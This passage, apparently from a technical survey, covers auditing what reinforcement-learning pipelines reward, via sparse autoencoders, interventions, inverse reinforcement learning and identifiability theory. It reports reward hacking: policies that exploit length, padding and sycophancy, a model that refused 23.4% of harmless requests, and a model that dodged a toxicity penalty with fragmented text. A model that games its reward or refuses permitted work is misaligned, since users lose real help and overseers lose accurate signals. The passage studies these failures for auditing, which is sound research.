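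Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found this problem in their own results. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, labelled them good and bad reasoning, and trained an SAE on a language model's activations as it read the solutions. The features that best separated the two groups scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation, and someone could easily have called them "reasoning features".

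The groups also differed in simpler ways. The median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. Given one solution from each group, a classifier that used only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section picked the good one about 70% of the time. A classifier that used the full text did so 75% to 84% of the time. No features in an SAE trained on ordinary text separated the groups, so Nagilla and colleagues attribute the 0.79 largely to overfitting.

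They conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The evidence for "mostly" is not strong, because the 70% figure has a margin of 20 points and removing the formatting cues hardly weakened the full-text classifier. Discovering a reward for completeness would still be useful to an auditor, but it would be a mistake to report it as a reward for good reasoning.

Nadaf calculated directions for six named concepts from contrasting texts and got a similarly puzzling result. In a reward model from the Skywork family, moving the activation towards "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and moving it towards "hedging" raised it by 0.71. The model might prefer both to a neutral tone, but more likely both directions also captured something else that the example texts had in common.

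Some developers try to avoid guessing by building labels into the reward model. ArmoRM, an open model, computes 19 component scores with labels such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. An auditor in 2026 tested whether the components measure what their labels claim. One test used 800 ordinary human comparisons. Another used pairs that differed mainly in the quality named by the label, according to separate human ratings. The table shows how often each component gave the higher score to the preferred response, or to the one with more of the quality:

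| Component | Ordinary comparisons | Pairs differing mainly in that quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The ordinary comparisons are a poor test of the labels. Even if a component measures verbosity perfectly, its scores will conflict with the choices of people who prefer short answers. The sample also included comparisons of harmlessness, where the better answer may be a less helpful one, such as a refusal.

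On the targeted pairs, the verbosity component clearly measures verbosity, and the complexity component probably measures complexity, although that test had only 35 pairs. It is less clear that the helpfulness component measures helpfulness. Four other components identified the more helpful response more often, at 71% to 72%. Its scores also had a 0.94 correlation with the correctness scores, so a high helpfulness score may simply mean that the answer is right.

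### Checking a name by intervention

Researchers who work on internals answer that they can test a doubtful label for a feature by changing the feature. For example, Fein and colleagues weakened the penalty for hedging by removing one direction from the activations. They calculated that direction by subtracting the average activation for plain quiz answers from the average for the same answers with a hedge in front. Because the question and answer were the same in both versions, the direction was less likely to reflect other attributes than one based on naturally occurring examples.

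The change carried over to different texts. When the original and altered reward models disagreed on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the responses chosen by the altered models as sounding more uncertain. The effect of removing a length direction also carried over, cutting the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt by more than half, to 0.04. For both hedging and length, the intervention had the effect its name suggested.

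The same method could not isolate sycophancy, because the altered models agreed less with users' suggestions, whether right or wrong. Different names may also refer to overlapping features. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that responses exploiting sycophancy and responses exploiting length occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's activation space. A detector trained on one also detected the other, and a policy trained to exploit one also exploited the other more.

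An intervention can also show that a feature matters less than its correlations suggest. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) identified individual neurons whose activity correlated with length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the prompt, then fixed them at their median values. For one reward model, this raised accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was better only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. The chosen neurons may have carried little of the preference for length, or other neurons may have compensated.

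Such compensation is one reason the contributions to a score may not predict the effect of an intervention. Nadaf split the scores of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, among the 64 components in each model's 32 layers. He then replaced each component's activity on a better response with its activity on a worse one. The components that contributed most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, although each average comes from only three pairs of responses. In one Skywork example, the last layers contributed most of the points, but replacing activity in the first layer changed the score most.

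That pattern is less damaging than it appears. The first layer carries information about which words are in the text, so replacing its activity is close to replacing the response. The last layers may only assemble a judgment that earlier layers made. If "length" contributes three points in the final layer, an auditor therefore knows how the score adds up, but still needs an experiment to find out which property of the text produced those points.

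The most direct experiment varies the named attribute and its likely confounder separately. For the reasoning features, an auditor could write four versions of each solution: sound and complete, sound but cut off before the answer, flawed but complete, and flawed and cut off. A feature's activation should change with soundness if it detects reasoning, and with the presence of the answer if it detects completeness. Nagilla and colleagues did not run any interventions, so their features have not been tested this way. The auditor still has to think of the confounder and write clean edits, as in controlled editing, but a feature's activation can show which attribute the reward model is detecting even when several others also change the score.

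## Reconstructing the reward from the trained model's behaviour

Inspecting a reward model requires its weights, and most other audits require at least its scores, but outsiders often have neither. For many open models, they can download only the versions from before and after post-training. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward from those two versions.

Advocates of this approach argue that the difference between the model before and after training reflects everything that training rewarded, or at least everything that altered the model's behaviour. A pipeline may combine a reward model, a judge, several filters and an undocumented rule added late. All of these can affect the trained model, but an audit of the reward model covers only one of them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also produces a scorer, which the auditor can study with the other methods.

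### Reading the reward off two models

Write p₀ for the old model's probabilities and p₁ for the trained model's. If training reached the best policy, the exponential formula applies:

p₁(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by p₀(y|x), taking logarithms, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(p₁(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where β is the price of drifting from the old model. The last term cancels when the auditor compares two responses to the same prompt.

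Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question. Training raises the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.5, so the probability of the second falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The log ratios are log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 and log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47, so the first answer's reward was 1.39β higher than the second's. Someone who sampled only from the trained model would see the two answers equally often and might conclude that training rewarded them equally.

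An outsider rarely knows β. The gap is 1.39 points if β is 1 and 0.14 points if β is 0.1, but the first answer scores higher in both cases.

Researchers call the log ratio an implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation puts it in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry loss, which lets developers train a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so these seem to show how much each token contributed to the reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes training methods that use such token-level scores. It points out that one of these methods fits only the total for a complete response, so the running total partway through may be misleading.

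Christian and colleagues used log ratios to compare existing models and ran into a problem with very rare tokens. If a junk token goes from one chance in a trillion to one in a hundred million, its log ratio is 9.2, ten times that of the answer that rose from 0.2 to 0.5, though neither model would ever produce it. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p₀ + p₁) · log(p₁/p₀).

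With this weighting, the answer scores 0.32 and the junk token scores less than a ten-millionth. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority. The weighted score picked out those words better than any alternative they tried. However, the weighting also means that a response that training rewarded strongly will score close to zero if the model still rarely gives it.

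They then treated a Llama model as if somebody had trained it from a Gemma model, and asked which one-word answers to "the greatest thing ever" would score highest under the imaginary reward. "Freedom" ranked first, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a piece of formatting. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which included models with up to 70 billion parameters.

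Nobody trained Llama from Gemma, but the formula yields a reward for almost any two models, so finding one is not evidence that a selection process applied it. The same problem can arise within a single pipeline, because many developers first fine-tune a model to copy example answers, without scoring its outputs. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) derives a form of IRL that reduces to this copying when one term is set to zero. The paper uses it to train models and extract rewards from the examples, not to audit a pipeline. An auditor who wants to isolate what reinforcement learning rewarded should start from the checkpoint after the copying stage, if the developer has released it.

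### Finding a reward that puts the trained model ahead

Auditors who can sample from a model but cannot read its probabilities can use maximum-margin IRL, an older technique from robotics. It treats the trained model as an expert and represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. It looks for weights, capped in overall size, under which the expert scores higher than its closest rival by the widest margin. It then builds a new rival that scores well under those weights and repeats the search, stopping when no choice of weights gives the expert a clear lead.

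For example, suppose the trained model's answers average 0.8 on politeness and 0.5 on length, and the old model's average 0.2 and 0.4. With the old model as the only rival, the best weights are 0.99 for politeness and 0.16 for length. A new model built to do well under this reward might average 0.9 on both features and overtake the trained model. When this new model is added as a second rival, the best weights become 0.58 and −0.81, which put the trained model ahead of both. The trained model could have written longer answers and didn't, which is evidence against a reward for length.

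In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique to language models. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, by reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They paired non-toxic outputs produced after training with toxic outputs produced before it. A linear layer on top of the language model's activations learned to score the non-toxic text higher, with a heavier penalty for pairs it ranked incorrectly.

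The recovered rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the original reinforcement learning had gone badly and barely changed the outputs, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, which is chance. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using this drop to diagnose a failed training run.

The high figures are weak evidence that the method can audit a pipeline, because Joselowitz and colleagues already knew the criterion and had sorted the pairs by toxicity. A scorer trained to separate toxic from non-toxic text will learn to detect toxicity, whatever the pipeline rewarded. The recovered rewards also did slightly better on the test sentences than the classifier that had supplied the true reward, but a faithful copy would have shared the classifier's mistakes. The accuracy is also uncertain, because according to a separate breakdown,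 the smaller model's reward caught only half of the toxic test sentences and passed nearly all of the non-toxic ones, which would make it about 75% accurate.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained the starting models again, using the recovered reward. The table shows how likely the models were to produce toxic text:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
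|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

Training on the recovered reward made the smaller model about as safe as training on the true one. For the larger model, even the true reward hardly changed anything, so the close match between the two results is of little use to an auditor.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, addressed some of these weaknesses. It used one continuation from before training and one from after training for each prompt, and estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The estimation ran in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. If the distribution is wide, the auditor knows that many different rewards fit the behaviour.

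The warning proved useful, because a model that Bou and colleagues trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments, repetition and abrupt endings. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent. But a narrow distribution does not prove that the reward is right. Each round adds data, which narrows the distribution even if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features.

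The method also did less well on helpfulness, a broader quality. The recovered reward scored the trained model's response higher about 73% of the time, and using a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion barely improved this. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning from Failures* that recovered rewards work better for retraining when the method concentrates on the hardest pairs, which the current reward misranks or scores almost equally.

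### Picking the trained model's response out of a line-up

For their system *IR³*, Beigi and colleagues mixed one response from the trained model with four from the old model for each prompt, and trained a scorer to pick out the trained model's response. They did not sort the responses by any quality first.

The scorer never has to calculate Z(x), which would require a sum over every possible response. The reason is easiest to see with two candidates, y₁ and y₂, one from each model:

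1. If the trained model wrote y₁, the probability of seeing this pair is p₁(y₁) · p₀(y₂). By the exponential formula, this equals p₀(y₁) · p₀(y₂) · exp(r(y₁)/β)/Z.
2. If it wrote y₂ instead, the probability is p₀(y₁) · p₀(y₂) · exp(r(y₂)/β)/Z.
3. Both expressions contain p₀(y₁) · p₀(y₂)/Z, so this factor cancels when the auditor compares them.
4. The chance that the trained model wrote y₁ is therefore exp(r(y₁)/β) divided by the sum of exp(r(y₁)/β) and exp(r(y₂)/β).

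With more candidates, the sum has more terms. In the earlier example, the chance that the trained model wrote the first answer is (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. A scorer that learns these four-to-one odds has learned, from samples alone, a gap of log 4 = 1.39, the same gap that the log ratios gave.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama 2 7B that they had each trained on one of five known reward models. The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards in every case, but its detailed results are lower, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. They also agreed on about nine in ten of the responses that belonged in the top tenth, where a policy is most likely to exploit a flaw. The method needs a lot of data. The best correlation fell to 0.79 when the researchers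 cut the training examples from 50,000 to 5,000.

They then trained a new policy from the old model on each recovered reward and compared it with the policy trained on the true reward. The next table gives the results, along with those for two methods that copy the trained model without recovering a separate reward. GPT-4 determined the win rates by comparing each policy's responses with the original trained model's.

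| Policy | Average true reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the trained model's outputs | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original trained model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The recovered reward reproduced the original behaviour almost completely, but direct preference optimisation, which just treated the trained model's responses as better than the old model's, reproduced it slightly better. Matching the behaviour is therefore a limited test of the recovered reward, and comparing that reward directly with the true one gives stronger evidence.

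### Which features count as hacks

Even a scorer that agrees with the true reward is a neural network that can't be interpreted directly, so Beigi and colleagues split its scores into contributions from SAE features. They then looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of responses already known to exploit the reward.

The method flags any feature that raises the reward and contributes more than two standard deviations above its normal amount on the known exploits. Suppose a feature for caveats normally contributes 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but contributes 0.5 on the exploits. That is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it. Suppose a feature for correctness normally contributes 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contributes 2.1 on the exploits. The method treats it as legitimate, even though it adds far more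 to the score.

For a model that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o's descriptions grouped into wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19 features linked to refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. As one of their repairs, Beigi and colleagues penalised the flagged features and trained the overcautious model again. It then refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and refused harmful ones slightly more often.

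The paper's abstract reports precision above 90% for this step. Its detailed results use a different measure, the chance that a randomly chosen exploit gets a higher hacking score than a randomly chosen normal response. This was 86% to 91% across three kinds of exploit. A simple rule written for each kind scored 58% to 79%, and did best on long answers.

The auditor has to supply between 100 and 500 examples of the exploit, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor who can collect hundreds of padded answers already suspects that the pipeline rewards padding. The method can then break that suspicion down into specific features, but it would not have flagged goblin metaphors for an auditor who had never noticed them.

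An auditor without such examples could still inspect the features with the largest weights, or have a language model propose criteria from the recovered scores. Beigi and colleagues did not try either approach.

### The same meaning in different words

An auditor who plans to edit responses has to choose between scoring them with a separately trained scorer and with the log ratio. Both measure the same thing in theory, but rewording a response can affect the two scores very differently.

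Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models on the same comparisons. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models, which compute a score from the last internal state, still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit ones were right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

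A training step raises an explicit reward model's score for any response whose internal representation resembles that of the chosen one, and paraphrases usually have similar representations. An implicit reward can rise only if the response becomes more probable. Next-token probabilities add up to one, so making "Yes" more likely leaves less probability for other words that fit in the same place, such as "Sure". Training that rewards agreement can therefore lower the implicit reward for agreeing in other words.

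Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for one-token answers, assuming that training leaves the internal representations fixed. In that case, an implicit reward does no better than chance on pairs of answers absent from the training data, while an explicit one can still rank them correctly. They also rejected the alternative explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a route-finding puzzle on a network, an implicit reward model recognised correct routes 99% of the time but failed to produce any.

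The gap was smaller on ordinary data. After training on a general chat dataset, explicit reward models ranked 75% of new pairs from that dataset correctly, and implicit ones 65%. On maths and code, which the training data did not cover, implicit models did better, ranking 72% of pairs correctly compared with 62% for explicit ones.

This is a problem for controlled editing. If an auditor removes the flattery from a response and the log ratio falls, it may have fallen because the new wording is less typical of the trained model. Rewriting the response twice, or comparing several paraphrases of each version, would help separate the effect of the flattery from the effect of the wording. A scorer like the one in *IR³* is an explicit reward model and should be less affected. Razin and colleagues tested only models trained directly on comparisons, so it is unclear how strongly the problem affects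 policies trained by reinforcement learning on an explicit reward.

### Fitting a few named goals

A more restrictive approach gives up on recovering the whole reward and estimates how a model weighs a handful of goals that the researcher has chosen. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model that psychologists had developed to explain white lies. Somebody has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the speaker chooses among eight verdicts, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The model assumes that

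P(verdict) is proportional to exp(α · (w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · image)).

Information measures how well the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion, and kindness measures how favourable an opinion the listener will infer. Image measures how clearly the verdict shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best verdict. The formula for the speaker's choice has the same exponential form as the policy formula, but it leaves out the old model's probabilities and its reward has only three terms.

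The approach needs only answers to multiple-choice questions, so Murthy and colleagues could apply it to closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When they told the models to make the listener feel good, the weights on information and kindness were low and the weight on image was high. The models seemed to project kindness more than act on it, a pattern the researchers had predicted for sycophancy. They did not test any model trained to be sycophantic, so the link to sycophancy is tentative.

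They also followed eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models (Llama and Qwen), two preference datasets and two training methods. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The dataset designed for truthfulness and instruction-following raised the weight on information more than the one designed for helpfulness and harmlessness. But the starting model mattered more than either the dataset or the training method. An auditor who fitted the weights only at the end would have credited the pipeline with preferences that the starting model already had.

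The fitted weights predicted new answers with about half the error of randomly chosen weights. This is some evidence that the three goals describe the models' choices, but a different set of goals might do better. The method can't find a goal that the psychologists left out, and somebody has to build a new model for each domain.

### Larger models and mixed rewards

The experiments that compared a recovered reward with a known one used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Nobody in this line of work has made that comparison for a frontier model. Outsiders usually cannot sample from the earlier versions of closed models, though the developers could make the comparison themselves.

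Bigger changes in behaviour may also make the line-up less informative. If the trained model always begins with a long reasoning section and the old model never does, a scorer can get every round right by checking for that section, and may learn little else about the reward. Comparing checkpoints from closer together in training should help, because their outputs overlap more.

Real pipelines also combine several rewards, but each of Beigi and colleagues' experiments used a single reward model. They recovered ArmoRM, which has 19 component scores, least well. That is a reason to test mixed rewards, though one case can't establish that they are harder to recover.

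The formula shows what to expect if developers train in two stages, each with its own reward and its own penalty for drifting from the model before it. If both stages reach the best policy, the log ratios add up:

log(p₂(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) = r₁(x, y)/β₁ + r₂(x, y)/β₂ + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose the first stage gives 2 points for a correct answer with β₁ = 1, and the second gives 0.1 points per hundred words with β₂ = 0.05. Dividing each reward by its β gives 2 in both cases, so the recovered reward gives the same weight to a hundred extra words as to a correct answer. This accurately describes the combined effect of training, but no designer chose that weighting, and an auditor who has only the first and last models cannot tell which stage to repair. An auditor who also had the checkpoint between the stages could recover the two rewards separately. A developer could test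 this by training a small model on two known rewards, first in sequence and then together, and checking whether the recovered reward weights each one correctly.

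## Can outputs settle what was rewarded?

Reconstructing a reward from two models requires assumptions about how training works. Sceptics argue that behaviour can never determine the reward, because more than one reward always fits. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) raises the practical worry that two rewards can produce identical outputs during training but encourage very different behaviour once the inputs change. Practitioners accept that the reward is never unique, but reply that auditors need to identify only the differences between possible rewards that matter to a decision, such as whether another round of training will lengthen the answers.

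Which side is right depends on the kind of ambiguity. Four changes to a reward leave the evidence as it was:

| Change to the reward | Why the evidence stays the same |
|---|---|
| Add a constant c to every score for one prompt | (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂ |
| Double both the reward and β | exp(2r/2β) = exp(r/β) |
| Move points between two features that always occur together | If z₁ = z₂, then az₁ + bz₂ = (a + b)z₁ |
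| Change the score of an output absent from the candidate pool | No comparison involves that score |

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards matters only if somebody compares scores across prompts. Rescaling the rewards doesn't matter if the auditor only wants to know which features the process favours, but it does matter for predicting how strongly a new training run will push the model towards them. For preference data, the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale by assuming a set amount of noise in the verdicts. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that in a similar model with an unknown amount of noise, multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number doesn't change the probabilities.

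The sceptics' argument is stronger when features occur together or outputs are missing. Either way, an inferred reward can fit all the evidence and still give the wrong prediction for the next prompt.

### What optimal behaviour leaves open

The sceptical argument goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterised all the rewards that make an observed behaviour optimal. The basic result assumes that the observer knows the environment and what the agent would do in every situation, and that the agent acts optimally. As Amin and Singh restate the condition in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a reward fits exactly when the agent could not raise its expected total, with later rewards counting for less, by switching to a different action in any situation. A reward of zero for everything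 always fits, because every behaviour then earns the same total. If a model always gives answer B to the science question, any reward that scores B at least as high as A, C and D fits.

A KL penalty weakens this result considerably. By the exponential formula, a reward that scored every answer equally would leave the starting model unchanged, so any change in behaviour rules out such a reward. Ng and Russell's result applies in full without the penalty, so the sceptics' argument is stronger for the many reasoning models trained that way than for older chatbots.

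A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had asked which changes to a reward are safe when nobody knows the environment. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each situation s. Potential shaping adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. This never changes which policies are optimal, and neither does multiplying the reward by a positive number. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other change can make the agent's best policy a bad one in some environment, unless we know more about the environment.

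In a lecture on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives an example of an unsafe change. In 1998, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and collected the bonus on each lap. A reward based on a potential would have penalised the cyclist for moving away, making the net bonus for a full circle zero.

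For a language model, a situation is the prompt plus the text so far. Suppose a three-sentence answer earns 0, 0 and 2 points for its sentences. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at the start, 3 after the first sentence, 1 after the second and 0 at the end, shaping changes these rewards to 3, −2 and 1, but the total is still 2. An auditor who works from the model's behaviour therefore cannot tell which sentence earned the points. If the potential is always zero at the end of an answer, shaping can change the total only by the same amount for every complete answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect the auditor's comparisons between those answers.

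### What each kind of data determines

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned the dispute into a question with a definite answer. For each kind of data, they worked out which rewards would produce exactly the same data. They then asked whether a given use of the reward can tolerate that ambiguity, meaning that all those rewards lead to the same result. Their theorems cover sequences of decisions. For single responses compared within a prompt, they reduce to the following:

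| Unlimited data of this kind | What it determines about the responses it covers |
|---|---|
| Exact scores | The scores |
| Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise of known size | Differences between scores |
| Comparisons without noise | The order of the scores |
| A policy that follows the exponential formula, with known β | Differences between scores |
| A policy that gives all the best responses and no others | Which responses share the top score |

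An auditor can learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfectly consistent ones. If a judge prefers the long wrong answer D to the short correct answer A 62% of the time, the auditor can infer that D's reward is half a point higher. If the judge prefers D every time, the auditor learns only that D's reward is higher. Inferring the size of the gap depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge.

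The table supports the practitioners' view for some purposes. A developer who will use a reward only for best-of-n sampling needs to know only the order of the scores, so noiseless comparisons are enough. Predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also requires the differences between scores. Both conclusions hold only for the responses the data cover.

Rewards that train the same behaviour in one environment can favour different behaviour in another. Suppose that in training, half of users thank a model for asking a clarifying question and half complain. A reward that ignores their replies and a reward that gives one point for thanks and takes one away for a complaint both average zero, so they train the same behaviour. If 80% of users complain after deployment, the average under the second reward falls to −0.6, and asking is no longer worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues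 proved more generally that when the new environment responds differently from the old one, rewards that fit the old data equally well can imply any average reward in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on what happens next, so it is more relevant to assistants that use tools or hold conversations than to single answers.

Observing behavior in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can choose how the environment responds needs only a few experiments to recover the reward up to a constant and a change of scale, though the observer cannot rule out a reward of zero. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which has a similar effect to a KL penalty. They showed that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing it at work in two sufficiently different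 environments or with two different discounts. An auditor of language models could look for two policies trained on the same reward model from different starting models, though few developers release such pairs.

### When the optimiser is unreliable

All these results assume the auditor knows how well the agent pursues its reward. A person who keeps missing trains may not want to catch them, or may plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what an observer can learn about an agent's preferences without knowing how well the agent pursues them.

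We can describe an agent as a reward and a planner that turns any reward into behaviour. For any reward and any observed behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore its reward and always behave the same way. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily identify the reward, since the planner could be unreliable in those too.

Such a planner seems contrived, and the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair, and argued that this preference fails:

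1. A short program can compute the behaviour from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A short program can also build absurd pairs from the behaviour. One combines a planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.
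3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. An agent that skilfully pursues a goal is about as simple to describe as one that pursues the opposite goal and always fails.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give any chosen pair a short description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person's aims and biases is more complex than the absurd pairs, because it contains judgments that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. If so, preferring simpler explanations would count against the realistic account.

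A training pipeline can fail to optimise its reward fully. Suppose a reward model gives two points for a correct science answer and nothing for length, with β at 1. A setting in the training code stops the model from writing fewer than 100 words, so it never produces the correct 50-word answer A during training. Training makes the long correct answer B 7.4 times as likely as the wrong answers C and D, but leaves A only as likely as C and D. An auditor who assumes perfect optimisation will conclude that A earned two points less than B and report a penalty on short answers. The developer could then spend weeks trying to fix a penalty that the reward model doesn't have.

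Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some assumption that the behaviour cannot supply. Practitioners can reasonably reply that for a training pipeline, much of this assumption is a fact about a program, whereas for people it is a judgment about what counts as rational. The developer can check that the code maximises the reward instead of minimising it, look up β and find the minimum length. An outsider can run a similar optimiser on a known reward and see whether the inference method recovers it. Beigi and colleagues ran such a test of *IR³*, though only with their own training recipe. An auditor who can score texts directly with the reward model can find out what it favours without knowing about the optimiser.

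### Three rewards for the same top answers

Suppose that a log contains scored answers to history questions. Every top-ranked answer is both long and full of citations, and every low-ranked answer is short and has none. At least three rewards fit:

| Answer | In the log? | Length only | Citations only | One point for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with citations | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Short, without citations | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
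| Long, without citations | no | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Short, with citations | no | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the auditor can score new texts, removing the citations from a long answer while keeping its length separates the three rewards. The score will be 2, 0 or 1 if the edit changes nothing else. But there may be other candidates, such as a reward that gives 2 points to answers with both features and 0 to the rest. This reward and the citations-only reward would both give the long answer without citations 0. Scoring the short answer with citations would separate them, because it earns 2 points under the citations-only reward and 0 under the other.

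An auditor who has only the two models can sample from them to look for the missing combinations. Suppose the starting model writes each of these combinations 1% of the time and each of the two common kinds 49% of the time, and training follows the exponential formula with β = 1. In 1,000 samples from the trained model, the auditor should expect about 18 long answers without citations if the reward is for length, 2 if it is for citations and 7 if it is for both equally. These counts differ enough to help tell the rewards apart, but a log of 50 answers could easily have contained neither rare kind.

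If the starting model never produces one feature without the other, sampling cannot show which reward was used. In that case, all three rewards also train the same policy on these prompts, so practitioners can fairly say the difference does not matter yet. It will matter when the developer reuses the reward model on casual questions, where answers rarely have citations. The length-only reward would then favour padding, unlike the citations-only reward.

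Some methods choose among rewards that fit the data equally well without making the choice obvious. Bou and colleagues estimate a distribution over rewards, starting from the assumption that each feature's weight is probably near zero. If length and citations always occur together in a log, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The assumption splits that sum equally, so the most likely reward gives one point for each.

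The method's measure of uncertainty can hide this problem because it approximates the weights as independent of each other. Suppose two weights each start with a standard deviation of 1, and the data fix their sum to within about 0.1. The correct standard deviation for each weight is 0.71, since points can still move from one feature to the other, but an approximation with independent weights gives 0.1. Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, but their estimates would also narrow in this case, where the ambiguity remains.

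Joselowitz and colleagues found this ambiguity in practice. Eight reward models, saved at different points in a single run of their method, all classified toxic text well, but some gave large penalties for toxicity and others gave large bonuses for its absence. They regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that best suits the task. That may help when training a new model, but an auditor who wants to know what the old pipeline rewarded can't choose on that basis.

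When several explanations fit a choice equally well, people usually use background knowledge to pick one. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State, probably for its small classes rather than because it comes first in the alphabet. Such knowledge is a less reliable guide to reward models, since few people would have guessed that a leading one favoured triple spaces.

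### Comparing rewards without the harmless differences

To decide whether two rewards differ in a way that matters, an auditor needs a measure that ignores constants and scale. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes any potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample, called the coverage distribution, and reports the distance

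D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. For single responses, putting a reward in standard form amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score.

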